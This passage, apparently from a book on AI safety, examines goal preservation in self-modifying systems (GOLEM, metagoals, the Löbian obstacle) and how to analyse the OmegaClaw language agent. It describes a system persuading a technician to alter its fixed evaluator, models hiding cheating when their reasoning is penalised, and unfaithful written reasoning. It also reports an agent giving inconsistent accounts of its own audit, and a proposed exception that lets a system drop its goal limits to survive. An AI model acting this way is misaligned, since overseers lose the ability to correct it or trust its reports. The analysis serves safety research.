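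A proof that two programs behave the same would be useful for a rewrite that only makes the code faster, but not for one that makes the robot cleverer, since the new version is supposed to behave differently. For the second kind of rewrite, the developers need to prove that the new version still has a particular property, such as never moving the arm while a child is within a metre.

The claim is most believable for small programs with precise rules. Goertzel was talking about a blockchain, where a typical property might be that a contract never pays out more money than it holds. Proving this would resemble the proof that ECAN's currency adds up. He told Shapira that the bottleneck for properties that involve people is the lack of a formal model of the human world.

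If a program can change its own definitions after deployment, a proof about the deployed version may apply for only a few minutes. Every rewrite would have to pass the checker again, and the checker would have to be kept where the program couldn't edit it.

### A thousand rewrites

In *On the Preservation of Goals in Self-Modifying AI Systems* (2008), Goertzel describes the danger of goal drift, in which an AI gradually changes its code and unintentionally ends up with different goals. How serious this is depends heavily on how errors accumulate.

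Suppose each rewrite keeps the goals intact with probability 0.999, and the rewrites are independent. The chance that the goals survive a thousand rewrites is

0.999^1000 ≈ 0.37

An agent that rewrote itself every ten minutes would make about a thousand rewrites in a week. To have a 99% chance of keeping its goals for that week, it would need a failure rate of about one in 100,000 per rewrite. By the 3/*n* rule, showing that it had such a rate would take about 300,000 test rewrites without a failure.

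In this calculation, any change of goals is permanent. The outlook is much better if later rewrites can repair earlier mistakes. Let *e* be the share of test situations in which the system's current goals favour a different action from its original goals, so 0 means complete agreement and 1 means complete disagreement. Suppose each rewrite shrinks the existing error to 0.9 of its size and adds at most 0.01:

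*e*(*n* + 1) ≤ 0.9 · *e*(*n*) + 0.01

Starting from 0, the error can reach about 0.065 after ten rewrites and 0.0995 after fifty. It cannot exceed 0.1, because at that level the repair removes 0.01 per rewrite, as much as a new mistake can add. In general, the limit is the largest new error divided by the share of the old error that each rewrite removes.

The limit depends heavily on how much error the repair removes. If each rewrite removes only 1% of the existing error instead of 10%, the limit rises from 0.1 to 1, which gives no protection. Without any repair, the error can reach 1 after a hundred rewrites.

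The assumption that errors shrink depends on four conditions. The system would need a reliable record of its original goals, because comparing each version only with the previous one would let small changes accumulate. It would need a way to tell when its behaviour had departed from those goals, including in situations the designers never considered. The limit of 0.01 would have to hold for every rewrite, since one disastrous change could do more damage than the repair could undo. Finally, the part that makes the repairs would have to keep working. If each rewrite has one chance in a thousand of permanently disabling it, the probability that it still works after a thousand rewrites is again 0.37.

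### GOLEM and its fixed parts

Goertzel's first detailed answer was to let the system improve every part of itself except the parts that judge changes, which stay fixed. He sketched the idea in *Chinese Parent Theorem* (2010). The title comes from a friend's remark that a self-modifying AI needs a traditional Chinese parent to keep reminding it of its goals. He later called the design GOLEM, for Goal-Oriented Learning Meta-Architecture. It can be wrapped around other AI systems, including OpenCog.

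In the 2010 version, a rewrite would happen roughly like this:

1. A repository stores what the system has done, what state it was in, and what it knew about its surroundings.
2. A searcher looks for new programs, including candidates for the operating program, which controls the system's actions.
3. A predictor estimates how likely each candidate is to lead to each possible future.
4. A fixed tester checks the predictor against the repository, by seeing how well it would have predicted the past.
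5. The goal evaluator, which is outside the system, scores each possible future. Those futures include the system's own internal state.
6. A fixed metaprogram installs the candidate with the highest expected score. It also uses the searcher to find better searchers and predictors.

The expected score of a candidate *P* is

value(*P*) = Σ Pr(*W* | *P*) · score(*W*)

with the sum taken over all possible futures *W*. One of the evaluator's goals is to preserve this whole arrangement, so it should give a low score to any future in which the system has tampered with the evaluator.

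Whether the metaprogram installs a risky candidate can depend on how low the evaluator scores futures in which it is disabled. Suppose the current program has an expected score of 0.7. A candidate has an 80% chance of leading to a future with a score of 0.9 and a 20% chance of disabling the evaluator. If the evaluator scores the second future at 0, the candidate's expected score is 0.72, so the metaprogram installs it. If the evaluator scores that future at −1, the candidate's expected score is 0.52, so the metaprogram rejects it.

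Goertzel calls a system that keeps its goals "steadfast". He conjectured that someone could prove GOLEM steadfast if the goal evaluator works correctly and nobody interferes with the hardware. He had completed part of a proof when he published the sketch. Four years later, *GOLEM* (Goertzel, 2014) still offered only an informal argument that the design may preserve its goals while its intelligence improves radically.

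GOLEM supplies some of what the repair assumption needs, because it compares each version with a fixed standard and doesn't revise the part that makes the comparison. The predictor is probably its weakest component. Even if it has predicted the past well, it may not predict the effects of a much more capable program that can do things the system has never done before. The metaprogram also favours candidates whose results the predictor overestimates, much as MOSES favours programs that were lucky in training.

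A reader of the 2010 sketch suggested first proving that the system wouldn't "wirehead" itself, meaning give itself high scores without achieving anything. Goertzel replied that it could do this only by modifying the evaluator or the surrounding architecture, so proving that these stay the same would be enough. Such a proof would rule out tampering, but if the evaluator counts smiles, the system could still get high scores by flattering people.

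Goertzel thought the evaluator was the hard part. As the world changes and the system learns more about it, the details of the goals have to change while their spirit stays the same. People disagree about what the spirit of a goal is. If another GOLEM supervises the evaluator's changes, that GOLEM needs its own evaluator. The series has to end with something else, such as a person, a fixed program or the combined judgement of many people.

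### How a fixed part can fail

A fixed part can limit how much a system improves. GOLEM's tester uses a simple method to judge predictions, and the system can't replace that method even if it later invents a better one. A fixed evaluator might also be unable to represent a harm that the system discovers later. *The General Theory of General Intelligence* (2021) therefore distinguishes a fixed GOLEM from an adaptive one, in which these parts can change. The fixed version should be easier to prove things about, but the adaptive version can learn more and doesn't permanently bind an advanced mind to rules that much less advanced minds wrote.

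A system may also get round a fixed part, and Goertzel later turned against relying on them. In *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution* (2024), he argues that unchangeable components, guardrails and AI guardians won't work at or above the human level, because the parts that can learn will often find ways around the parts that can't. He adds that a system that talks to people can ask, bribe or persuade someone to change a supposedly unchangeable component. For example, a robot that can't edit its evaluator might convince a new technician that the evaluator needs an update, which would violate GOLEM's assumption that nobody interferes.

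These are good reasons not to rely on a fixed part alone, but weaker reasons to leave it out, because bribing a technician is harder than editing an Atom and someone may notice the attempt.

### Goals about how goals change

Goertzel's alternative is a metagoal, a goal about how the system's other goals may change. In the simplest version, the system tries to make each change to its goals smaller than the one before:

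*d*(*G*(*t* + *N*), *G*(*t*)) < *c* · *d*(*G*(*t*), *G*(*t* − *N*)), with *c* < 1

Here *G*(*t*) is the set of goals at time *t*, *N* is a fixed interval, and *d* measures how different two sets of goals are. If *c* is 0.9 and the first change is 0.1, the second must be below 0.09 and the third below 0.081.

The changes fade away, but the goals may still end up far from where they started. Adding up all the changes gives

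0.1 + 0.09 + 0.081 + … = 0.1 / (1 − 0.9) = 1

If *d* measures disagreement on the same scale as before, that total is enough for complete disagreement with the original goals. With *c* = 0.5, the total would be only 0.2. So the metagoal limits drift well only if the first change is small or the later ones shrink quickly. The metagoal shrinks the latest change, whereas the repair assumption requires the system to shrink the accumulated error.

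To argue that such a system would settle down, Goertzel uses the contraction mapping theorem. It concerns a rule *F* that always brings any two points closer together by at least a fixed factor:

*d*(*F*(*x*), *F*(*y*)) ≤ *c* · *d*(*x*, *y*), with *c* < 1

In a suitable space, repeating such a rule always leads to the same point, wherever it starts. For example, repeatedly halving a number and adding 3 gives 3, 4.5, 5.25 and so on when starting from 0, and 13, 9.5, 7.75 and so on when starting from 20. Both sequences approach 6.

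Goertzel applies this to an AI in four steps:

1. Describe the system by the probabilities of its possible states, including its goals, over a period of time.
2. Let *F* be the rule that turns the probabilities for one period into those for the next.
3. Argue that the metagoal makes *F* a contraction on average, because the system keeps working to reduce changes in its goals.
4. Conclude from the theorem that the probabilities approach a single stable pattern. Random events will still disturb the goals, but only slightly.

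The third step is the weak one, because the metagoal compares one system with its own past, while the theorem requires any two systems to become more alike. Suppose one robot wants to please Hugo and another wants to annoy him. If neither ever changes its goals, both are stable, but they never become more alike, so *F* isn't a contraction.

If *F* really were a contraction, the result would be worse for safety, because both robots would end up with the same pattern of goals whichever goals their designers had chosen. The theorem is therefore a poor basis for arguing that a system will preserve its initial goals. A better argument would need to show that a system which starts with good goals stays near them, even if other systems end up elsewhere.

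Goertzel says his proofs are only rough sketches, and he lists seven ways the argument could fail. The system might put too little effort into the metagoal, or its surroundings might disturb its goals faster than it can steady them. A rare catastrophe could outweigh thousands of quiet periods. The measure *d* might leave out something important, such as a difference between two goals that shows up only in emergencies. Small changes might cause sudden jumps in behaviour. The system might have several stable patterns and switch between them. It might also gradually rewrite itself in ways that get around the metagoal.

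He also lets the system revise the metagoal and the measure *d*, as long as it keeps those changes small too. This is more flexible, but the system would then be changing the measure it uses to track its own drift.

He also proposes metagoals for "moderated goal evolution", which let goals keep changing at a limited pace. If the limit is 0.01 per interval, the goals could be completely different after a hundred intervals. Part of his argument here uses Schauder's theorem, which guarantees that a rule leaves at least one point unmoved under these conditions:

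- **Continuity.** Small changes to the system's state lead to small changes in its later behaviour, at least in terms of probabilities.
- **Convexity.** A mixture of two workable patterns of behaviour is also workable.
- **Compactness.** The system stays within a limited range of possibilities, for example because its hardware is limited.

Schauder's theorem doesn't show how to find the fixed point or guarantee that the system will approach it. Goertzel therefore proposes that the system search for stable versions of itself, perhaps by simulating many variants, which would take enormous computing power. He expects that having to predict its own variants would give the system a reason to stay simple enough to understand itself, but people might still find it incomprehensible.

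In practice, he thinks a system would combine several metagoals. In one of his examples, the system tries to keep its goals stable or change them slowly, but it could set both aims aside and modify itself more adventurously if it can't survive or grow while pursuing them. A safety analyst should object to this exception, because people most need to be able to predict a system's goals when its survival is at stake.

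In 2026, Goertzel told Shapira that he had convinced himself mathematically that systems above some threshold of intelligence can keep their goals stable, because they could simulate the effects of a rewrite before making it. He hadn't managed to show this for roughly human-level systems, which would come first and have less capacity to model themselves. Goertzel says the stage between human-level AI and superintelligence worries him most.

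### Trusting an equally strong successor

In 2013, Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described what they called the Löbian obstacle, a difficulty with trying to avoid all these probabilities by letting the system make only changes that it can prove safe.

Suppose an agent acts only when it can prove, in a formal system *T*, that the action is safe. It wants to build a cleverer successor that follows the same rule. The agent can't check each of the successor's actions in advance, because the successor will think of actions that the agent can't. It has to reason in general terms that the successor will act only if *T* proves the action safe, and that whatever *T* proves is true, so the action will be safe.

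The agent can't prove the middle part of that reasoning within *T*. In 1955, the logician Martin Löb published a proof that if *T* can prove "if *T* proves this statement, then it is true", then *T* can prove the statement itself. If *T* could prove that conditional for every statement, it could therefore prove every statement, including "it is safe to drop this block on a child", which would make its proofs useless.

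A stronger formal system can prove that a weaker one is sound, so the agent could build a successor that relies on proofs in the weaker system. But that successor's own successor would have to use a still weaker system, and so on. An agent that started with a thousand such levels would use them up in a thousand rewrites.

Researchers have found partial ways round this. Also in 2013, Paul Christiano and colleagues showed that a logic that assigns probabilities can describe its own probabilities almost exactly without contradiction. In 2016, Scott Garrabrant and colleagues described logical induction, a method that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and learns to treat its own later, better-informed estimates as reliable. But its guarantees apply in the long run, and it needs far too much computing power to use in a robot. Goertzel made a similar complaint to Shapira about the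 Institute's work in general, saying that the theory works best with nearly unlimited computing power and doesn't seem to reveal much about systems that are only just big enough for general intelligence.

The obstacle applies only to an agent that has to trust a successor's future proofs without seeing them. Engineers can still prove that a particular program has a particular property, such as that the gate never releases a block beside a child, and they can repeat the proof for each new version.

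PLN avoids the obstacle in another way, by working with probabilities instead of requiring proof. But if a system accepts any rewrite it estimates to be 99.9% safe, the risk accumulates as in the first calculation. Even if its estimates are perfectly calibrated, its goals have only a 37% chance of surviving a thousand independent rewrites at that level of risk.

### Preserving the wrong goal

All these methods could work perfectly and still preserve a mistake in the system's goal. If the flattering robot's goal is really "make the teacher smile", a version that keeps that goal through a thousand rewrites will still flatter her, and will probably be much better at it.

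Stability can also undo corrections. Suppose a developer notices the flattery and changes the goal, so that the robot acts differently in 40% of test situations. If the robot's repair mechanism still compares it with the original goal, it will treat the correction as an error. If each rewrite shrank that error to 0.9 of its previous size, seven rewrites would remove more than half of the correction.

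The developer therefore also needs a way to change the stored original, but the robot, or someone who wants to misuse it, could try to exploit it. A reasonable compromise would be to require several people to approve a change of goals, keep the approval process outside the AtomSpace, and stop all self-rewriting until the analyst has traced the new goals. The approvers could still make a bad decision, especially if the robot is good at persuading them. But as long as the robot is no cleverer than they are, they have a fair chance of noticing the mistake and reversing it.

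## Analysing a system in which a language model is one of the modules

Unlike CogPrime, the Hyperon agents that people could run in 2026 include a large language model, which reads the conversation so far and writes the next step. The main example is OmegaClaw, which already rewrites some of its own code. It still has an AtomSpace and PLN, so an inspector can query what it has stored. But if the language model makes the decisions, those queries may show very little about what the agent will do.

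### How OmegaClaw works

Patrick Hammer, a researcher at SingularityNET, wrote the first version after Goertzel challenged him to improve on OpenClaw, an open-source program that lets a language model operate a computer. *Build Agentverse agents and connect them to OmegaClaw*, a guide for developers, gives enough of the code and settings to show roughly how it runs:

1. A message arrives through a chat channel, or a timer wakes the agent after ten idle minutes.
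2. The control loop, about 200 lines of MeTTa, puts together a prompt. It includes a list of the agent's skills, the last 30,000 characters of its history and the results of the skills it has just used.
3. The language model picks a skill, such as searching the web, running a command on the computer, looking something up in memory or asking PLN for a conclusion.
4. The loop runs the skill and adds the result to the next prompt. It can continue for 50 turns after a message from a person.

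Besides PLN, the agent can use Non-Axiomatic Logic (NAL), another method for reasoning under uncertainty. The guide describes both reasoners as "orchestrated by the LLM", so the language model largely determines when they run.

The start-up code stores each setting as a definition among the program's Atoms, so an inspector can look it up, but conflicting definitions can be added, just as they could for the safe distance. The chat channel is also an interface, and according to the guide, anyone who joins an unattended public channel gets full access to the agent and to whatever it may do on its owner's machine.

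In *Wild Times in the AGI Lab*, Goertzel describes the first OmegaClaw agent, Max Botnick, as ordinary language models with a "thin but real" layer of symbolic memory and reasoning. The agent does not yet have sophisticated inference control or creative concept creation. Goertzel claims that people who talk to it notice "more sense of a there there" than with a standard chatbot, though this is an impression rather than a measurement.

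HyperClaw, which Goertzel proposed in February 2026, would give the symbolic side more control. Video Highlight's *Hyperclaw* reproduces a description of its three main elements. Context Frames record the state of a task, Module Spaces put a uniform interface around each module, and MeTTa rules determine which modules get attention. A first version would coordinate several language models on research projects, and a second would have PLN and MOSES work together over a shared AtomSpace. The description also includes contracts that would give each module only the permissions it needs; CogPrime had no such contracts.

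In *Seeding RSI Toward ASI*, Goertzel says his team is gradually moving the "nexus of control" from the language model to the AtomSpace. This is a developer's claim about work in progress, and it implies that the language model still had much of the control when he wrote it.

### Language agents in general

OmegaClaw is one of many language agents. In 2023, Sumers, Yao, Narasimhan and Griffiths proposed CoALA, a common framework for describing such agents. CoALA divides a language agent into memories, actions and a decision procedure. Some actions affect the outside world, while others retrieve a memory, reason or store something new. In each cycle the agent proposes actions, evaluates them, selects one and carries it out.

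Applied to OmegaClaw, the framework separates what an inspector can read from what they can't:

| Part in CoALA | In OmegaClaw | What an inspector can read |
|---|---|---|
| Working memory | Mainly the current prompt | The text, if the developer keeps it |
| Memory for events and facts | History file, stored notes, AtomSpace | The text and the Atoms |
| Procedural memory | MeTTa code, skills and the language model's weights | The code, but not the weights in any comparable way |
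| Decision procedure | The loop calls the language model, which picks a skill | The choice and any reasons the model writes down |

Many agents of 2026 keep their goals and memories in plain text files. *Mind Your HEARTBEAT! Claw Background Execution Inherently Enables Silent Memory Pollution* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which separate files hold the agent's instructions, its persona, facts about its owner and its long-term knowledge. The program loads these files into the prompt at the start of a session, and the agent can edit them while it works. *SemaClaw* (2026) points out that a tool that writes to lasting memory changes how the agent behaves in later sessions, so a bad output can do damage long after the user has forgotten it.

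*PRO-LONG* (2026) distinguishes an agent's accessed state, which is what the language model has in its prompt at a given moment, from its accessible state, which is what it could look up with a tool. This distinction also matters for safety analysis, because a safety rule in the AtomSpace is only accessible and has no effect on the next action until something retrieves it. ECAN created a similar problem in CogPrime, where a relevant fact could fail to reach the attentional focus.

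### Which module makes the decision?

Suppose a preschool uses an agent like this to answer messages, and Bob writes that he will collect a girl called Mia at three. The AtomSpace contains the rule that only people on a child's pick-up list may collect the child. PLN would give a probability of 0.05 that Bob may collect Mia. The agent replies, "Fine, see you at three."

Everything an inspector can read in the AtomSpace is correct. The language model may never have called PLN, or it may have received the 0.05 and written a friendly reply anyway. Reading the 200 lines of MeTTa wouldn't tell an inspector which happened, because they show how the agent carries out a decision but very little about what it will decide.

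The analyst can find out by changing one module at a time and comparing the agent's behaviour. Simply removing the language model is a poor test. OmegaClaw can't answer without it, but it can't answer without electricity either. Replacing it with another model is more informative and quite easy, since the provider and the model are both settings. The test could go like this:

1. Save a copy of the agent's memory and restore it before every run, because the memory survives restarts.
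2. Give the agent 200 requests and record what it does.
3. Repeat the run without changing anything, since a language model can answer the same request differently.
4. Replace the language model and run the requests again.
5. Put the original model back, then switch off the symbolic modules one at a time.

With invented results, the comparison with the first run might be:

| Change | Requests that led to a different action |
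|---|---|
| None | 8% |
| Different language model | 46% |
| Empty AtomSpace | 21% |
| PLN switched off | 10% |

Here the choice of language model affects by far the most decisions, and the stored knowledge clearly has an effect too. The analyst can conclude little from the figure for PLN because it is so close to 8%. The analyst would need about 3,200 requests in each run to distinguish 10% from 8% reliably.

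A module can be important even if it changes only a low percentage of replies. A module that blocks unauthorised pick-ups might change one reply in 500, and that reply could matter more than all the others. The requests should therefore include plenty of cases where the module ought to change the reply.

Switching a module off can also hide its influence. Without PLN, the language model might reach the same conclusion from the pick-up list. A better test is to leave PLN running but change its answer from 0.05 to 0.95. If the agent refused to let Bob collect Mia before the change and now allows it, PLN's answer controls the decision. If the agent still refuses, something else controls it.

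Goertzel proposes similar tests for OmegaClaw. If an agent gets lost in a maze, the tester can give it a perfect map, then return its own map and give it a perfect planner, to see which one fixes the problem. With three new mechanisms, he would test all eight combinations, including none and all three. This also gives a way to measure synergy, which CogPrime's designers had seen only in simple cases. For two modules X and Y, it is

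synergy = score(XY) − score(X) − score(Y) + score(neither)

If an agent answers 60% of questions correctly without either module, 70% with the AtomSpace, 62% with PLN and 85% with both, the synergy is 85 − 70 − 62 + 60 = 13 points. An analyst who tested PLN only by adding it to the bare agent would measure a gain of 2 points, although removing it from the full agent would lower its accuracy by 15.

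He would also run trials in which several versions of the agent start from the same saved state and go through the same experiences. For an agent that keeps rewriting its memory, these trials are at least as important as tests of single decisions, because a module that has hardly any effect today may determine what is in the agent's memory a month from now. His post describes the programme but reports no results.

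### Published comparisons

*Generative Agents* (Park et al., 2023) tested a language agent architecture by removing parts of it. The study put 25 simulated characters in a small virtual town. Each kept a written record of its observations, drew general reflections from them and wrote plans for the day. The researchers interviewed the characters with the full architecture and with parts removed, then asked people to rank the answers by how believable they were. The full version ranked highest. Removing reflections made the answers less believable, removing plans as well made them worse again, and characters without observations, reflections or plans ranked lowest. The written memories therefore made a difference, but the study measured this by the believability of interview answers and used the same underlying language model throughout.

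More recent comparisons come from ARC-AGI, a series of puzzle tests. Symbolica's *SotA ARC-AGI-2 Results with REPL Agents*, published in February 2026, claims that 350 lines of Python around a language model raised GPT-5.2's score by 10 percentage points and Claude Opus 4.5's by 20. The code around a model can therefore improve its score a lot, but it doesn't always help. ARC Prize's *ARC Prize 2026: ARC-AGI-3 Milestone Prize #1* reports that one prize-winning entry scored best with all its extra components switched off.

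These comparisons show that an architecture diagram is a poor guide to how much each part of a system contributes. None of them involved PLN or an AtomSpace, so they don't show which part of OmegaClaw makes the decisions.

### The argument for goals in plain language

Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini, both philosophers, argue that this kind of architecture could make AI considerably safer. In *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe* (2023), they compare language agents with systems that acquire their goals through reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for good results. They see three advantages:

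- Developers can state a goal in ordinary language, and the language model already has a good grasp of what people mean by it. They don't have to reduce the goal to a formula that rewards the wrong thing.
- The agent receives its goal directly. A trained system may instead learn something that merely went along with reward during training.
- People can read the agent's beliefs, goals and plans, and can explain its actions in the same way as they explain a person's.

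The first advantage is real, because a language model told to please the teacher has been trained on many descriptions of polite smiles and is less likely than the flattering robot to treat every smile as success. The other two are weaker because they assume that the written goal controls the action. Training, which includes reinforcement learning in most current models, also gives a language model dispositions that compete with the written goal. If the training rewarded agreeable answers, an agent with "check the pick-up list" among its goals may still tend to say yes to Bob.

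One test is to delete the sentence and see what changes. In *Goals That Grow Back*, Goertzel proposes using this test to distinguish goals that a system merely stores from those it "possesses". By his definition, a system possesses a goal if its ordinary processes restore both the goal and its control over behaviour after someone deletes it. He would damage a copy of the agent in measured amounts, for example by also erasing supporting memories, and record how long the goal takes to recover.

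He believes that OmegaClaw agents can possess goals in this sense, because a goal they pursue spreads through their long-term memory, but he wrote before the experiments were done. If he is right, a deleted goal can return, as the deleted rule about cats could, and anyone who checks only the explicit list of goals will miss some that still guide the agent.

The experiment needs a control that separates the effect of the agent's memory from that of the language model. If someone deletes the goal "be honest" and the agent stays honest, its memories may have restored the goal, or the model may have learned honesty in training. The analyst could instead use an arbitrary goal, such as mentioning beetles in every third message. A language model is unlikely to do that by default, so if the habit returns after the goal is deleted, it almost certainly came from the agent's memory.

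### Whether the written reasons are the real ones

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin and colleagues (2023) tested whether this text reflects what produced the answer. They gave models example questions in which the right answer was always (A). The models became more likely to choose (A) on new questions, but their explanations almost never mentioned the pattern. When (A) was wrong, models that chose it gave plausible arguments for it.

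Models trained specifically to reason do somewhat better. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to questions and looked at the cases where a model changed its answer to follow the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of those cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. These models are now old, but the experiments show that a model can explain its answer fluently and still omit the reason it gave that answer.

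Written reasoning can still help catch misbehaviour. Baker and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) found that a second model caught much more cheating on programming tasks when it could read the first model's reasoning as well as its actions. But when they penalised the first model for reasoning that revealed an intention to cheat, it learned to keep cheating without writing the intention down. Developers who train an agent until its notes look good may get the same result.

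In September 2026, OpenAI said that monitorability had fallen in GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model. Monitorability is how well an observer can detect a model's misbehaviour from what it writes while it works. So a more capable model can be harder to oversee. This matters for OmegaClaw because its owner can switch to another language model by changing a setting. The AtomSpace would look the same afterwards, but the analyst's evidence about how far to trust the agent's written reasons would be out of date.

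An agent is more likely to depend on its stored plans than on its written explanations, so the plans deserve more trust in that respect. A model can often answer a short question without the reasoning it writes, so that reasoning may have no influence on the answer. But an agent on a long task can't keep everything in its prompt. If it has to book a school trip over two weeks, its notes may be its only record on Friday of what it decided on Monday. An analyst can test whether the agent depends on its notes by editing them in a copy of the agent. If the notes name the zoo and the analyst changes this to the museum, the copy should book the museum. Even if it does, the notes may not explain why the agent chose the zoo.

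OmegaClaw's reports about itself need the same caution. Max Botnick told Goertzel about an earlier audit of seven beliefs it held about itself. It first said that five had been inflated and that only an outside challenge revealed this. Later in the same conversation, it said that its own audit had caught none and that the colleague who challenged it had caught two. These accounts could both be true if someone else found the other three, so an analyst would want to see the original record.

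The general point in that conversation is sound. Goertzel had written a paper on honesty with the help of several language models, and the agent objected that a system can't correct contradictions it doesn't notice. He added a limit on total dishonesty that applies only when

*λθ* > *B*

where *λ* is the penalty for dishonesty, *θ* is the share of hidden contradictions that audits expose, and *B* reflects the cost of honest repair. If audits expose nothing, *θ* is 0 and no penalty is large enough. The remedy is to schedule audits that compare different parts of the memory whether or not the agent suspects a problem.

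Goertzel writes in his subtitle that the agent then reprogrammed itself accordingly. But when he asked a few days later, the agent said it had built and validated the audit code, and that the code wasn't running in its continuous loop. By that account, the agent had written a remedy but not yet changed its behaviour. An analyst could have discovered this by checking which code ran, but would have been misled by reading the agent's stored plans.

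### How much a readable system can do alone

If written reasons are unreliable, a developer might prefer to leave the language model out. AlexNot, a program from 2026, gives an idea of what the system could lose. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger built it without any neural network to see how far symbolic methods could go on ARC-AGI-2. Each ARC-AGI-2 puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after some hidden change. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid.

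AlexNot looks for a short program that turns every "before" grid into its "after" grid. Its evolutionary search favours accuracy and simplicity, much as MOSES does, and hand-written pattern detectors guide the search. People can read every step. It costs about $0.000035 per puzzle, or less than half a cent for all 120 puzzles in the public evaluation set.

Case and Danger report that AlexNot solves 16 puzzles in that set, a score of 13.33%. They call this on par with the top three scores in the 2025 contest. That comparison is generous, because *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) lists those scores as 24.03%, 16.53% and 12.64%, so AlexNot would have come third, and the contestants faced a different, private set of puzzles.

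OpenAI reports 95.0% for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-2. This figure and AlexNot's are both self-reported, and they may not come from the same puzzles. The *ARC-AGI-2 Technical Report* (2026) lists public, semi-private and private evaluation sets of 120 puzzles each, so a direct comparison is fair only if OpenAI used the public set, as AlexNot did. Symbolica did use the public set, and it reports 85.28% for Claude Opus 4.6 inside its agent, or roughly 102 puzzles to AlexNot's 16. Public puzzles may have been in the language model's training data, which would inflate its score, but that is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

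Even if Symbolica's agent solved all 16 of AlexNot's puzzles, a readable solver of this kind could have replaced the agent on only about one in six of the puzzles the agent solved. In a hybrid agent that performs near the current level, the language model probably finds most of the answers. Case and Danger, who don't recommend a return to purely symbolic AI, combined AlexNot with NVARC, the neural system that won in 2025, and report 31.53% on the contest leaderboard. That is 7.5 points above NVARC's winning score, but the live leaderboard uses the semi-private puzzles and the final ranking used the private ones, so the difference doesn't reliably show how much AlexNot added.

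More of the checking can rely on the system's readable parts. Symbolica's agents write and run code, and a person can read that code and test it on the example grids even if the process that produced it is obscure. An agent in the *PRO-LONG* experiments wrote a script that replayed every action in its log to verify that its model of a game predicted what had happened.

This works well for puzzles because the examples expose a wrong rule. The preschool's agent has no examples to show whether Bob may collect Mia, but it has the list. A developer could add a few lines of ordinary code that block any pick-up confirmation unless the sender's name is on the list, like the gate in front of the robot's arm. The agent would need to send confirmations through a fixed form so that the code could recognise them, and the language model must not be able to edit the code or the list. The check would then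 work whichever model the owner chose. However, it couldn't tell whether a message sent in the name of Mia's father really came from him, and if the agent had to judge that from the wording, the language model would again be making the decision.
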